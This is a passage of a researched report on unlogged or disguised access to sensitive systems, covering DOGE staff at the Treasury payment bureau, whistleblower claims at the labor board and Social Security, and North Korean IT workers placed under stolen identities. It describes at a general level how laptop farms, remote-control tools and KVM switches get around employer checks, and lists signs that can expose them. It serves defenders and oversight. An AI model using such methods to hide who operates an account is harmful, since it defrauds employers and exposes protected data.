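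1. Employee A asked a member of the bureau's staff for a spreadsheet of payments by USAID, the foreign-aid agency. It listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts paid between 22 and 24 January.
2. Employee A forwarded the file to employee B's bureau email account.
3. On 30 January, employee B emailed it to two members of the DOGE team at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Employee B had not obtained the approval that the rules required.
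4. The file had a password, but the password was in the same email. Anyone who could read the message could open the file, so GAO treated it as unencrypted.

The bureau had data-loss prevention software on its laptops, but had set it mainly to look for personal information going outside the federal government, and the two recipients had federal addresses. The bureau also had not set the software to recognise information about payments to particular people or organisations. Such information is harder to detect than a Social Security number, which has a fixed format that software can search for, because a name beside a sum of money looks much like the contents of any other spreadsheet.

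Bureau staff also review a daily report of outgoing emails that contain personal information, but that report, too, left out emails to other federal agencies, so this second check missed the message. Officials said that employees send too much payment information each day to check it all, and the Treasury's lawyers called such a review infeasible. Reading every message may well be infeasible, but automatically blocking unencrypted files would take much less labour, because the sender would have to encrypt the file before sending it.

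Staff found the email only when they examined employee B's laptop after the resignation. They judged the disclosure "low risk" because the file contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or dates of birth. GAO asked for evidence that the privacy officer had agreed, but officials had none. They said the conversation took place by phone, and the head of the privacy office had since retired.

The email also shows the limits of restricting accounts, because setting every permission on employee B's account correctly would not have stopped the file from leaving the bureau. Employee B sent the email the day before gaining access to any payment data. The spreadsheet came from a different database and reached employee B through a colleague and employee A.

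### The six recommendations

GAO addressed six recommendations to the bureau, which agreed with three and took no position on the others:

| Recommendation | The bureau's response | GAO's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the minimum screening for broad access to payment data | No position. It said the Treasury's security manual already sets minimum requirements | The policy grades jobs by risk but does not set the screening needed to see all payment data |
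| 2. Require security and privacy training before broad access | Agreed. Staff will complete training before they get access | None needed |
| 3. Verify that employees have signed the security rules before they get broad access | No position. It said its own staff already sign, and that the Treasury now has a process for its employees | Neither body has supplied documents showing that the new process exists |
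| 4. Verify that the access granted matches the access approved | Agreed. It will update its procedures | None needed |
| 5. Create a process for exit interviews and signatures when people leave suddenly, and apply it quickly to employee B | No position. It said its exit procedures do not cover Treasury employees | The bureau's written procedures make no such exception |
| 6. Block emails that carry unencrypted payment information outside the agency, or include emails to other agencies in the review | Agreed. It will add data-loss controls | None needed |

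In August 2026, GAO still listed all six recommendations as open, meaning it had not yet confirmed any action by the bureau, though some of the work may have been under way. The fifth is the hardest to carry out late, because employee B had left eighteen months earlier and had no obvious reason to return for an interview.

### The case for the administration

The administration's central argument is that these were government employees doing authorised work. Considerable evidence supports this. The President had ordered agencies to open their systems, the Treasury had appointed both people and approved their projects, and managers had approved employee B's access. Nobody used a false name or a stolen password. The General Services Administration staff who received the spreadsheet were also federal employees.

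In a June 2026 audit, the Treasury Office of Inspector General called the bureau's access controls "generally adequate" and found that staff had followed the procedures for granting and removing access for 19 of 20 users. It confirmed the missing signature, the email and the mistakenly granted power to change data, but found no evidence of fraud. The bureau's management accepted the aims of all nine recommendations. The bureau's commissioner, Timothy Gribben, said in a letter to GAO that MeriTalk quotes that the bureau had made "significant efforts" on security and was still improving.

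The figure of 19 out of 20 also suggests that the bureau's routine worked for ordinary staff but failed for a newcomer with political backing who wanted access quickly, which is when an agency most needs its routine to work.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Under Fire After GAO Audit* describes a congressional hearing at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he would take responsibility. He also insisted that the access had in effect been "read only", and said that the department had "tightened protocols", without giving details. In fact, the account could change data for part of two days, though the person probably had no more than read-only access in practice, because they had no login until after the correction.

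### The contractor's warning and the critics' case

The Washington Post (2025) reported the best-known warning, in which a contractor running a threat-intelligence centre for the bureau called DOGE's access an "unprecedented insider threat risk". In an assessment that reached Treasury officials on 3 February 2025, the contractor recommended suspending the access immediately and searching the payment system for any changes that DOGE affiliates had approved.

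The contractor was Booz Allen Hamilton, a large supplier to the federal government, and one of its subcontractors had written the warning. According to Virginia Business, citing Bloomberg, the subcontractor wrote in the draft that even read-only access was probably the greatest insider threat the bureau had ever faced. Booz Allen said the comments were unauthorised and did not represent its views, and it dismissed the subcontractor.

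The audit neither proves nor refutes the warning, which was a judgement about risk rather than a report of misuse. It does show that two days after the warning, the bureau gave employee B a login for the Secure Payment System. Employee B had sent out the spreadsheet four days before the warning, and nobody in security had noticed. The search that the contractor recommended would have missed this too, because it covered only changes and employee B had only sent a copy.

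Pigman (2025), in *Elon Musk's young engineers pose 'the single greatest insider threat risk'*, quotes stronger criticism from the security specialists Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, who wrote that DOGE's work across the government might be the most consequential security breach in its history. They were especially worried about the removal of career officials, because changes to critical financial systems had traditionally needed several authorised people. The Treasury audit found much less harm, though it covers only one department and two people. Pigman's statement that virtually none of DOGE's staff had been through vetting also needs qualifying for employee B, whose vetting the Treasury had begun but not finished.

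By GAO's dates, employee B could see payment data for about a week. Warren and Wyden mistakenly wrote to Bessent in July 2026 that the Treasury had given a DOGE employee improper access for "over a year". They also asked whether anyone else had received improper access after 11 April 2025, where the audit stops, and what exactly the DOGE staff had looked at, both of which remain unknown.

### The part that nobody can reconstruct

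Employee A never had an account on the payment systems. Bureau staff instead gave this employee what they called "over the shoulder" access, which meant Employee A could ask them to open any payment system and show particular data on the screen. This seems more cautious than providing an account, because the employee could not operate the systems directly.

Employee A's access left no usable record. The logs show a member of the bureau's staff opening files as usual, but not that employee A was watching over their shoulder. Officials told GAO that they therefore could not list the systems employee A had seen. The auditors could describe employee B's access almost hour by hour, but when they published their report they were still trying to establish employee A's. Microsoft's use of escorts had left the same gap in the Pentagon's logs.

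The member of staff could have filled most of the gap in the evidence by writing down the time, the system, the data shown and the name of the person who asked. Without such notes, an auditor depends on people's memories, and employee A did not reply.

Part of DOGE's access stayed hidden despite the publicity. Senators, judges and newspaper readers all knew that DOGE was inside the Treasury, so people could ask for an investigation and sue, which they did within days. But they could not tell from this whether a DOGE employee could change a payment or what data had left the department.

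### How long the answers took

GAO published its audit on 28 April 2026, 446 days after employee B resigned. That was too late to suspend the employee's access or ask questions at an exit interview. The audit was useful mainly for fixing the bureau's procedures and correcting exaggerated accounts from both sides.

Some facts came out in court more than a year before the audit was published. Pigman reported that on 12 February 2025 an official acknowledged to a judge that a staff member should not have had full access to a system. The Treasury disclosed the email in sworn statements in March 2025. A lawsuit forces an agency to answer quickly, but the judge mostly sees what the parties submit, whereas GAO's auditors could check the tickets against the accounts.

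The auditors could do so only because the bureau gave them access. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, covers six other agencies and contains far fewer findings. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* describes an 18-month effort. Four agencies acknowledged that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but gave the auditors too little information to determine the extent of that access. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs answered none of the questions about access. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration disputed GAO's authority to conduct the audit, which GAO says the law clearly establishes.

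Two of the six agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, said they had identified no security or privacy incidents involving their DOGE teams. According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on the audit, GAO could not verify this because neither agency let it see the systems that track incidents and user activity. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service could also have said in good faith that it had identified no incidents on 5 February 2025, six days after the spreadsheet was sent out, because nobody had yet examined the laptop.

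## Whistleblower claims at the labor board and Social Security

Auditors at the Treasury could compare tickets, accounts and logs, but much of what the public knows about DOGE's access at two other agencies comes from employees who went to Congress under their own names. Daniel Berulis worked on cloud systems at the National Labor Relations Board, and Charles Borges was chief data officer of the Social Security Administration. Both described privileged access that their agencies' normal records did not capture. No overseer has publicly confirmed or rejected either man's central claim, although the government has since admitted to other lapses at Social Security.

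### What Berulis swore to

The board is a small, independent agency that investigates unfair labour practices and runs elections on union representation. Its case files can contain companies' confidential business information and the names of workers who want a union. Berulis signed his declaration under penalty of perjury on 14 April 2025. His lawyers sent it to the Senate Intelligence Committee and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees. The covering letter was Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

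According to Berulis, DOGE staff arrived at the board's offices around 3 March 2025, and an assistant chief information officer told him by phone that day that they were to have "tenant owner" accounts. A tenant is an organisation's entire environment in Microsoft's cloud. Berulis compared owning one to owning an office building, including its security cameras, because the owner also controls the logs. He could use his own most powerful role for at most an hour at a time, and had to give a reason and get approval each time. IT staff suggested that DOGE use the board's existing roles for auditors, which did not allow changes, but according to Berulis this was "not open to discussion".

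The same official said he had been instructed to keep no logs or records of the accounts created for DOGE, which is narrower than an order to stop all logging. Berulis heard about the instruction second-hand and did not claim to have seen it in writing.

He did investigate the systems himself, with colleagues, and reported several unusual signs:

- About 10 gigabytes of data left NxGen, the board's case management system. He later saw a similar spike in data leaving the board's network.
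- Records of recently created network resources were missing, and a monitoring tool was switched off.
- Someone had created a storage key that expired soon after use, which made it harder to find out what the key had been for.
- One account name began with "DogeSA", and a security scan found two other powerful accounts whose origin the staff did not know.
- Someone had turned off the requirement for a second proof of identity when signing in from mobile devices.
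- Someone using an internet address in Russia's far east tried more than 20 times to sign in to a new account, apparently with the correct password. A rule against foreign sign-ins blocked the attempts.

Berulis looked for innocent explanations by asking developers whether they had made the changes and checking the three closely audited accounts with enough permissions to make them. The accounts' activity did not match the changes, so something irregular quite likely happened.

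The evidence that DOGE was responsible is weaker. Berulis wrote that the board had too many generic administrator accounts whose use nobody audited, so someone else could have used one. He also wrote that he could not tell which accounts DOGE staff had used or when they were created. Yet he later said that many of the Russian sign-in attempts came within 15 minutes of DOGE engineers creating the accounts. He did not explain how he had linked those accounts to DOGE. The Russian address is poor evidence of who was involved, because people can route their traffic through computers in other countries.

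Berulis acknowledged that he could not prove which data had left or where it had gone. NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025), which made his claims public, reported that internal documents supported his account and that 11 technical experts had reviewed it. Experts can judge whether the signs resemble a theft, but they cannot recover records the board never kept.

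### The board's denial

Tim Bearese, the board's spokesman, said that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the board's systems. He also said that the board had investigated Berulis's concerns and "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred" (NPR, 2025). The White House did not address the technical claims in a statement to NPR (2025), but said that the President had ordered DOGE's work months earlier and that the team had been "extremely public and transparent", including at the board.

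Berulis said the investigation stopped early. In late March, the board's head of IT security decided to report the matter to US-CERT, a federal team that responds to cyber incidents. In early April, he and Berulis learned of instructions to drop the report. By then, an internal group that included Berulis had concluded that it probably could not find out more about what had happened.

The board may have had good grounds for finding no breach, but it could not have relied on the missing logs, because a missing log cannot show that nothing happened. It may point to concealment, depending on how often logs go missing for ordinary reasons. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% suspicion that someone took the files, and thinks a thief with full control would remove the logs 80% of the time. In an agency with excellent logging, where the same records would go missing by accident only 5% of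 the time, their absence should raise the suspicion to 64%. In an agency with poor tools, where they would be missing 40% of the time anyway, the suspicion should rise to only 18%.

These figures are invented, but the board was probably closer to the second agency. Berulis wrote that the board had no mature tools for detecting insider threats and that its network team could not analyse outgoing traffic because tools were "misconfigured or missing". The missing logs he reported are therefore weaker evidence than they would be at a well-monitored agency, and the board's denial is harder to verify.

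### What GAO checked at the board

On 28 April 2026, the day it released the Treasury audit, GAO published report GAO-26-108774 on the labor board. The report found that two DOGE staff seconded from the General Services Administration did not access the board's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025, the start and end dates of their secondment agreements.

The two asked for access to all seven of the board's human resources systems. One requested extensive powers, including a payroll role that would have let that person both submit and approve changes to pay. The board created network accounts for both on 24 April and approved access to two of the systems. Neither collected the laptop they needed to go further, and the board told the auditors it never learned why.

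| Evidence | What it showed | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request forms and approval messages | Which systems the two asked for, and the level of access for four of them | The requests for the other three were verbal, and the board had no record of the exact level |
| Interviews with board staff | Staff approved two requests, and nobody collected the laptops | The board deleted the accounts on the two systems in August 2025, before the auditors asked to see them, so they could not verify what those accounts allowed |
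| Sign-in logs | Nobody signed in to either person's network account | The logs covered only these two accounts |

The finding is convincing for those two accounts, because both people had to sign in to the network before opening any of the other systems, and the logs contained no such sign-ins. But Berulis had described unlisted accounts with generic names, and checking two known accounts would not reveal those. The seven human resources systems also did not include NxGen, the system he thought data had left.

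More importantly, the audit could neither confirm nor refute the allegation that had prompted public concern about DOGE at the board. Nearly everything the whistleblower described happened in March 2025, but the audit covered events only from 16 April. The auditors chose that date to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general, which was reasonable because two teams questioning the same witnesses can interfere with each other.

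Board officials told GAO's auditors that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, the day NPR published its story. If so, Berulis was wrong about who had arrived on 3 March. He described a black SUV entering the garage with a police escort and building security letting DOGE staff in. Visitor records or garage camera footage might settle this, and an administrator of the cloud systems could not normally erase them. GAO reported the officials' date but did not say whether it had checked any such records.

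The audit's title includes the dates, but readers can easily miss their significance. GAO's summary of the finding, in its September 2026 report on other agencies, repeats the dates in one sentence that does not mention March. Some coverage instead overstated what was lost. The deletion prevented the auditors from checking how much the accounts could do, but the sign-in logs survived. Yet beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), which reproduces part of a Wired article, says that the board deleted records that would have shown whether DOGE had used the systems.

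The inspector general had opened the investigation by May 2025, when, according to NPR, the board cited it as a reason to refuse records requests. Wired described the investigation as ongoing in July 2026, and no findings appear to have become public since, so the part of the story that GAO left to the inspector general remains unresolved.

### Borges and the copied database

Borges's claims concern the Numident, the database of everything people have submitted when applying for a Social Security card, including names, dates and places of birth, citizenship, and parents' names and Social Security numbers. In August 2025 his lawyers sent Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. Borges alleged that DOGE staff, by then employees of the Social Security Administration, had arranged to copy the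 live database into a cloud environment they controlled.

Much of his evidence consisted of internal emails and forms, which give a fairly detailed sequence for 2025:

1. On 10 June, a member of the group asked for a cloud environment that could hold Numident data. By the next day, the group wanted full administrative control of it.
2. On 12 June, a career official circulated a risk assessment that rated the plan "very high" risk. It warned that the administrators could make the data publicly accessible and that unauthorised access would have a "catastrophic impact". It recommended not using real data at all.
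3. By 24 June, the group had administrative control. Officials had not yet agreed to move the data, because they wanted to know how anyone would monitor it.
4. On 25 June, staff referred the transfer to Michael Russo, a former chief information officer of the agency whom the disclosure describes as DOGE-affiliated. He approved it.
5. On 15 July, Aram Moghaddassi, the chief information officer and another DOGE figure, provisionally authorised the system. He wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and accepted all the risks.

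The group went through an approval process to get the data, and agency policy left decisions about risks this high to the chief information officer. But two people connected with DOGE gave the most important approvals, so the process provided little independent judgement.

Borges complained that nobody outside the group could see who opened the copy of the data or what they did with it. He did not claim that a criminal or foreign state had obtained it. His job required full visibility of such systems, which he did not have here. When he asked questions in August, a colleague confirmed that the accounts complied with agency policy on creating accounts, and said that the group administered them itself and could reach both test and live data.

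*Whistleblower says DOGE copied Social Security data to insecure cloud environment* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that the agency's spokesperson said the data was in a "long-standing environment" and that the agency's systems had robust safeguards. The two accounts partly agree. According to the risk assessment, the new environment was a separate area within the agency's established Amazon cloud, so the agency could truthfully call the surrounding system long-standing. They disagree over whether anyone independent was monitoring the new area.

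### What the government admitted in court

A separate lawsuit produced firmer evidence. In February 2025, two unions and a retirees' group sued to stop DOGE from using Social Security data. A federal judge barred the access on 20 March, and the Supreme Court lifted the restriction on 6 June. On 16 January 2026, the Justice Department filed a notice correcting what the Social Security Administration had told the court. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the groups that sued, then sent a copy to the appeals court. The department stressed that its information came from the agency, whose review was continuing.

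The Social Security Administration admitted that members of its DOGE team had shared data through Cloudflare, an internet services company, from 7 to 17 March 2025. The agency had not approved Cloudflare for storing its data, and it did not learn of the practice until a review that used records obtained in October or later. It could not determine which data the team had shared, or whether the data was still on Cloudflare's server.

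On 12 March, the agency's then chief information officer swore that safeguards kept private and commercial servers from being integrated with its systems, and that the agency controlled and tracked access to all its records. The agency maintains that these statements were accurate. They may be literally true, because sharing links to an outside website does not necessarily connect a new server to the agency's network. But a judge reading them would have had little reason to suspect that staff were moving data outside the agency's security controls that same week.

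The notice also revealed that a political advocacy group asked two members of the DOGE team in March 2025 to analyse state voter rolls it had acquired. The group's stated aim was to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of the two signed a "Voter Data Agreement" in his capacity as an agency employee and sent it to the group on 24 March.

The agreement did not go through the agency's process for exchanging data. The agency said it had no evidence that anyone other than the DOGE team members involved knew about the agreement at the time. It discovered the agreement only in November 2025, during an unrelated review. The notice did not name the group or either employee. According to a footnote, emails suggested that the group might have wanted the team to match Social Security data to the voter rolls, but the agency had not yet seen evidence that anyone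 shared such data.

This is the clearest sign of a hidden outside interest at any agency covered here where DOGE staff worked. The employees had proper accounts, and the court knew they were part of DOGE. But neither the court nor the agency's management knew that one of them had also made an agreement with a campaign group.

The agency made several smaller corrections:

- On 3 March, a DOGE team member copied two DOGE associates outside the agency into an email to the Department of Homeland Security. The attached file probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The agency could not open the file to check, and did not know whether the two had the password.
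- On 24 March, four days after the court's order, a team member searched the Numident until about 9:30 in the morning. The agency cut off the team's access at about noon.
- After the order, the agency gave a team member access to ten sets of data that included personal information. It withdrew the access a week later and says that nobody used it.
- A team member had access to a call centre profile from 9 April to 11 June that could also show personal data. The agency does not know whether anyone viewed any.
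- The list of systems given to the court on 12 March had been incomplete. It omitted, among other things, a shared workspace open to six team members and a system of employee records.

In late December 2025, the agency made two Hatch Act referrals to the Office of Special Counsel over the dealings with the advocacy group. The Act restricts political activity by federal employees. Hiltzik (2026), in *Feds now admit DOGE accessed personal data at Social Security*, points out that the Act's penalties are mild. They include dismissal, a fine of up to $1,000 and a ban of up to five years on federal employment, which may matter little to someone who has already left. The Act also does not cover misuse of personal data.

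The court waited ten months for the corrections, and in that time the Supreme Court restored DOGE's access and the appeals court heard arguments. Swift argued that the new facts contradicted or cast doubt on what the government had told the appeals court. The agency says it believed its earlier statements when it made them, and the notice contains no evidence of deliberate deception. An honest declaration can still mislead a judge if the official who signs it does not know what the staff are doing.

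### What the admissions do not prove

The notice did not confirm Borges's main claim, though several commentators have treated it as if it did. It concerned Cloudflare in March 2025, while Borges described a copy in the agency's Amazon cloud in June and July. The government did not mention that copy. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, a newsletter from a group suing for the agency's records, nevertheless says that the filing "seemingly confirmed" his allegations. Hiltzik similarly overstates the voter agreement by describing it as an agreement to share Social Security data, which the government had not conceded.

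The notice gives some support to a lesser allegation. Borges had heard that officials were told on the evening of 21 March to restore access for two DOGE employees, a day after the court had barred it. He said that the security office withdrew the access on 24 March. The government admitted that somebody was still searching the Numident on the morning of 24 March, which fits his account, although the notice does not mention an instruction to restore access. Garcia (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the agency's inspector general that the filing "corroborates whistleblower disclosures". This is fair for the access in March, but not for the copy in June.

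The inspector general has published no known findings on Borges's disclosure. In a letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators repeated their November 2025 request for an investigation. According to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026), the inspector general told Congress in March 2026 that the office was reviewing a different complaint, from an anonymous whistleblower.

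That complaint alleged that a former DOGE software engineer had kept copies of two databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive, and wanted to share the data with his new private employer. The Washington Post (2026) could not confirm this. The man denied wrongdoing through his lawyer. The agency said it had found no evidence for the claims, as did the company after a two-day internal investigation. If the allegation were true, the case would be much more serious than that of a poorly monitored copy, because the data would have left the government for a company's benefit.

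GAO is also auditing DOGE's access at Social Security, according to TechSpot. If the audit covers only the period up to 6 June 2025, when the court restored access, it would include the Cloudflare links and the voter agreement but miss everything Borges said about the copied database.

### How the law protected the whistleblowers

Federal law forbids managers from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees for making protected disclosures. The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a similar wrong, but does not have to be right. This is why Borges's lawyers repeatedly used the phrase "reasonably believes". The standard suits cases of hidden access because the person reporting it rarely has all the evidence. Both men also used federal employees' legal right to give information to Congress.

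These rules concern what an employer does to an employee's job, but Berulis faced intimidation outside work. On 7 April 2025, while he was preparing his disclosure, someone taped a threatening note to his front door, with drone photographs of him walking in his neighbourhood. According to his lawyers, the note clearly referred to the disclosure. They speculated that the sender had access to the board's systems, but said they did not know who it was. Wired later reported that, days after the filing, Berulis had a minor car accident and found that someone had cut his brakes. His lawyers cited criminal laws against intimidating witnesses and obstructing Congress, but police cannot enforce those laws until they identify a suspect.

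The protection also did not give Borges the information he needed. He said the agency's lawyers had advised staff not to answer his questions, and three colleagues he had asked directly had not replied by the time he went to Congress. Senators later called him the agency's former chief data officer.

The whistleblower in the thumb-drive case stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. That made reprisals harder, but it also let the agency's spokesperson dismiss the claims to NPR as coming from "a singular anonymous source".

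## North Korean workers under borrowed identities

North Korea's government has placed thousands of IT workers in Western companies under other people's names. The employer creates an account for a real job and enters it in the access register, but a stranger abroad uses it. These accounts are harder for investigators to identify than those of DOGE's staff, who worked under their own names. US prosecutors have proved several of the North Korean schemes in court.

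The scheme's main purpose is to earn money for North Korea's government. The government takes an estimated 85–90% of what the workers earn, according to the FBI's public alert *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), and the income helps pay for its nuclear weapons. The workers also steal data, and some have used extortion and threats of violence to demand payment.

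### How a scheme places a worker

A typical placement goes as follows:

1. The organisers steal an American's identity, or pay someone to lend theirs.
2. They apply for remote jobs in that name with a false CV, and somebody gets through the interviews.
3. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper takes it in. Prosecutors call a home that hosts such laptops a "laptop farm".
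4. The helper keeps the laptop online and sets it up so that someone abroad can control it.
5. The worker does the job, often from China, and much of the pay goes overseas.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026) describes how Matthew Knoot of Nashville hosted laptops for a North Korean who worked under a stolen identity. Companies sent laptops addressed to "Andrew M." to Knoot's homes. Knoot signed in and installed remote-desktop software, which let the North Korean see the screens and operate the laptops from China, while the employers believed that Andrew M. was working in Nashville. The group reported most or all of the wages to the tax authorities in the name of the real Andrew M., who was not involved.

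Other helpers use a KVM switch, a small device that carries the keyboard, video and mouse signals of one computer to another. This is harder for a security team to detect than remote-desktop software, which appears in a list of the laptop's programs. The switch plugs into ordinary ports, and the laptop may register only a new keyboard and monitor.

The workers need a helper in the United States to receive the employer's hardware, get past checks on their location and pass identity verification, according to CrowdStrike, a security firm that assisted the FBI (quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries*, 2026).

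Only some helpers know what they are doing. According to the FBI, the workers look for Americans under financial stress and advertise simple freelance tasks, such as keeping a laptop at home. They may claim to be Eastern Europeans displaced by the war between Russia and Ukraine, or East Asians who need a temporary US presence. Knoot earned $15,100. Erick Prince, a New Yorker sentenced the same week, earned $89,000. He used his own company to supply "certified" IT workers to employers, although he knew they were abroad and using false identities.

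The FBI says that North Koreans who win a job increasingly pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. An employer that identified the person typing might therefore find a freelancer who doesn't know about the North Korean connection.

### How large the schemes are

The Justice Department's cases give a minimum for the scale of these schemes. In the largest recent case, the group of Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans, according to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026). Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland lent his own identity instead, according to the department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* (2025).

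| Case | Companies affected | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million for North Korea | 108 and 92 months in prison, April 2026 |
| Erick Prince | More than 64 | More than $943,000 in pay | 18 months, May 2026 |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | More than $250,000 in pay | 18 months, May 2026 |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong | At least 13 | More than $970,000 in pay | 15 months, December 2025 |
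| Ohio indictment of 14 people | More than 70 | About $3 million | Charges and two arrests announced in October 2026, no verdict |

An Arizona case was even larger. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports 309 defrauded businesses in the United States, two abroad, and 68 stolen identities. A total of the companies across all these cases would be misleading because the same employer may have been a victim in more than one.

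The payments per company are modest. In the Wang case they average about $50,000, which a finance department would see as ordinary salary. Employers often spent more on the clean-up than on the salaries. Companies paid the workers behind Knoot's laptops about $250,000, then spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems.

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions across 16 states in which investigators seized about 200 computers. From 21 to 25 September 2026, the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and KVM devices. The Justice Department (2026) announced these searches together with the Ohio indictment, and some coverage confuses the two. For example, ITPro's *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea* attributes the two arrests to the Texas operation. VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*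 correctly separates the two cases and adds that the department did not say whether it had arrested anyone in the Texas operation.

An FBI official in Dallas said that each seized laptop potentially represents one company. The 187 devices seized in Texas would then represent somewhat fewer than 187 employers, because some are KVM devices. The Texas searches found fewer than five devices per home on average. In October 2024, searches in the Wang investigation recovered more than 70 from eight locations, or about nine each. This fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that they lose fewer jobs in a single raid. But this compares only two sets of searches, and some of the Texas homes may have held no devices.

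Nobody knows how many workers remain undetected. Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* reports that CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026. The company's head of counter-adversary operations thinks these are only a small part of the total. He is probably right, since one firm cannot monitor every company, though CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in high estimates because it sells protection against the threat.

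### A confirmed case at a company that builds AI products

One of the Wang group's victims was a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, a conspirator abroad used the contractor's laptop to open its files. The stolen data included material the contractor had marked as subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, US rules that restrict the export of military technology.

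The Justice Department did not say whether the stolen files concerned AI. A maker of military equipment is a different target from a developer of large language models, but the route in would be much the same, because AI developers also hire software engineers and send them laptops. The department did not name the contractor or the companies in the Ohio case, so the public cannot tell how many of the victims were AI companies.

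### The aviation contract

Vong's case shows how such a worker reached a US government system. Vong, a naturalised US citizen, worked at a nail salon in Bowie, Maryland, and had no degree or software development experience. He told an FBI agent that a man calling himself William James had approached him through a mobile game and offered him a "legal" way to earn money. *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* (Gerut, 2025), which draws on court records, is the source for much of what follows about the interviews and Vong's dismissal.

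James lived in Shenyang, a Chinese city near North Korea, and the Justice Department believes he is probably North Korean. On 30 January 2023 he applied in Vong's name for a job at a technology company in Virginia that accepted only US citizens. The CV listed a degree from the University of Hawaii, 16 years of experience and a previous security clearance.

The company interviewed "Vong" twice by video. A senior developer conducted the first interview and recommended hiring the man based on his answers. On 28 March the chief executive conducted the final interview, in which the real Vong held up his Maryland driving licence and US passport. Both interviewers took screenshots, which investigators believe show two different men.

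The company hired Vong and assigned him to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contract involving software that monitored aircraft in flight. The software's users included the Defense Department and the Secret Service. The company sent Vong a laptop with administrator rights, which he used to install remote-access software for James. The FAA authorised Vong to receive an identity card for access to government buildings and systems.

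From March to July 2023, James did the work from China. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint Charges Two Men With Conspiracy To Commit Wire Fraud* (2024), one or more people in China used Vong's login to connect to a secure government website and attended the company's online meetings. Microsoft's escorts saw the commands they entered for engineers in China, but Vong was at the nail salon and did not see what was done with his login.

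The FAA could have known that the account existed, what permissions it had and which citizen it belonged to. It did not know who was using the account or that this person was probably working for North Korea, and neither the application nor the identity check would have revealed either fact.

A routine clearance application ended the arrangement. After sending Vong's details to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for access to classified information, the company learned that he might have another job and dismissed him. The chief executive showed Vong's picture to the senior developer only after the dismissal, and the developer said that this was neither the man he had interviewed nor the one who came to the daily meetings.

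The clearance process therefore found a second job, which many honest people have, and a question between colleagues revealed the impostor. The company had taken both screenshots by the end of March and could have compared them before giving anyone a laptop. A call to the University of Hawaii might also have shown that the CV was false.

Vong's other jobs were a larger problem. He admitted obtaining jobs at 13 or more companies between 2021 and 2024, and several of them hired out his services to other government agencies. *Maryland Man Sentenced for Scheme Allowing Foreign Access to US Gov't Systems* (Fang, 2025) gives the number of agencies as four. Each company saw him as one employee with one salary. His dismissal in Virginia did not end the wider scheme, and prosecutors filed their complaint about ten months later, in May 2024.

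The Justice Department's announcements do not mention any stolen data or sabotage in the FAA system, but some information probably left it. The FBI says these workers almost always take data, since most must record their screens to document their working day. They record on their own computers, which the employer's data-loss prevention software does not monitor. An employer could check every file that leaves the laptop and find nothing wrong, even though a complete recording of the work existed in China.

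### Signs that can expose a worker

**Delivery addresses.** The laptop has to reach the helper, so the worker may have to lie. CrowdStrike has seen workers claim a last-minute move to divert a delivery. ITPro reports that others have filed false police reports of a stolen laptop to get a replacement sent to a new address. When a staffing firm arranges the job, a worker may redirect the client's laptop without the firm noticing. An employer can check whether several employees share an address, but this works less well when each home hosts only a few laptops from different companies.

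**Remote-control tools.** The FBI names common programs such as AnyDesk and TeamViewer, and KVM products such as PiKVM. Some workers avoid both kinds of tool by controlling the employer's laptop from a second laptop. Many honest employees also use remote-desktop software, and IT departments rely on it for support.

**Connection delays.** Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between a laptop in Nashville and a worker in Shenyang, roughly 11,000 kilometres apart, takes at least a tenth of a second. The employer won't detect this delay by measuring the connection between its own servers and the laptop, because the laptop is in Nashville. The delay might show as a short pause before the worker reacts to something on the screen, but a slow home connection could equally cause this.

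**Shared or changing details.** In January 2025 the FBI advised employers to look for phone numbers and email addresses that appear on more than one application, according to TechTarget. The workers also change bank accounts, addresses and social media accounts unusually often, because companies keep closing their accounts. Some now rent an American's professional networking account with years of genuine activity to look more established.

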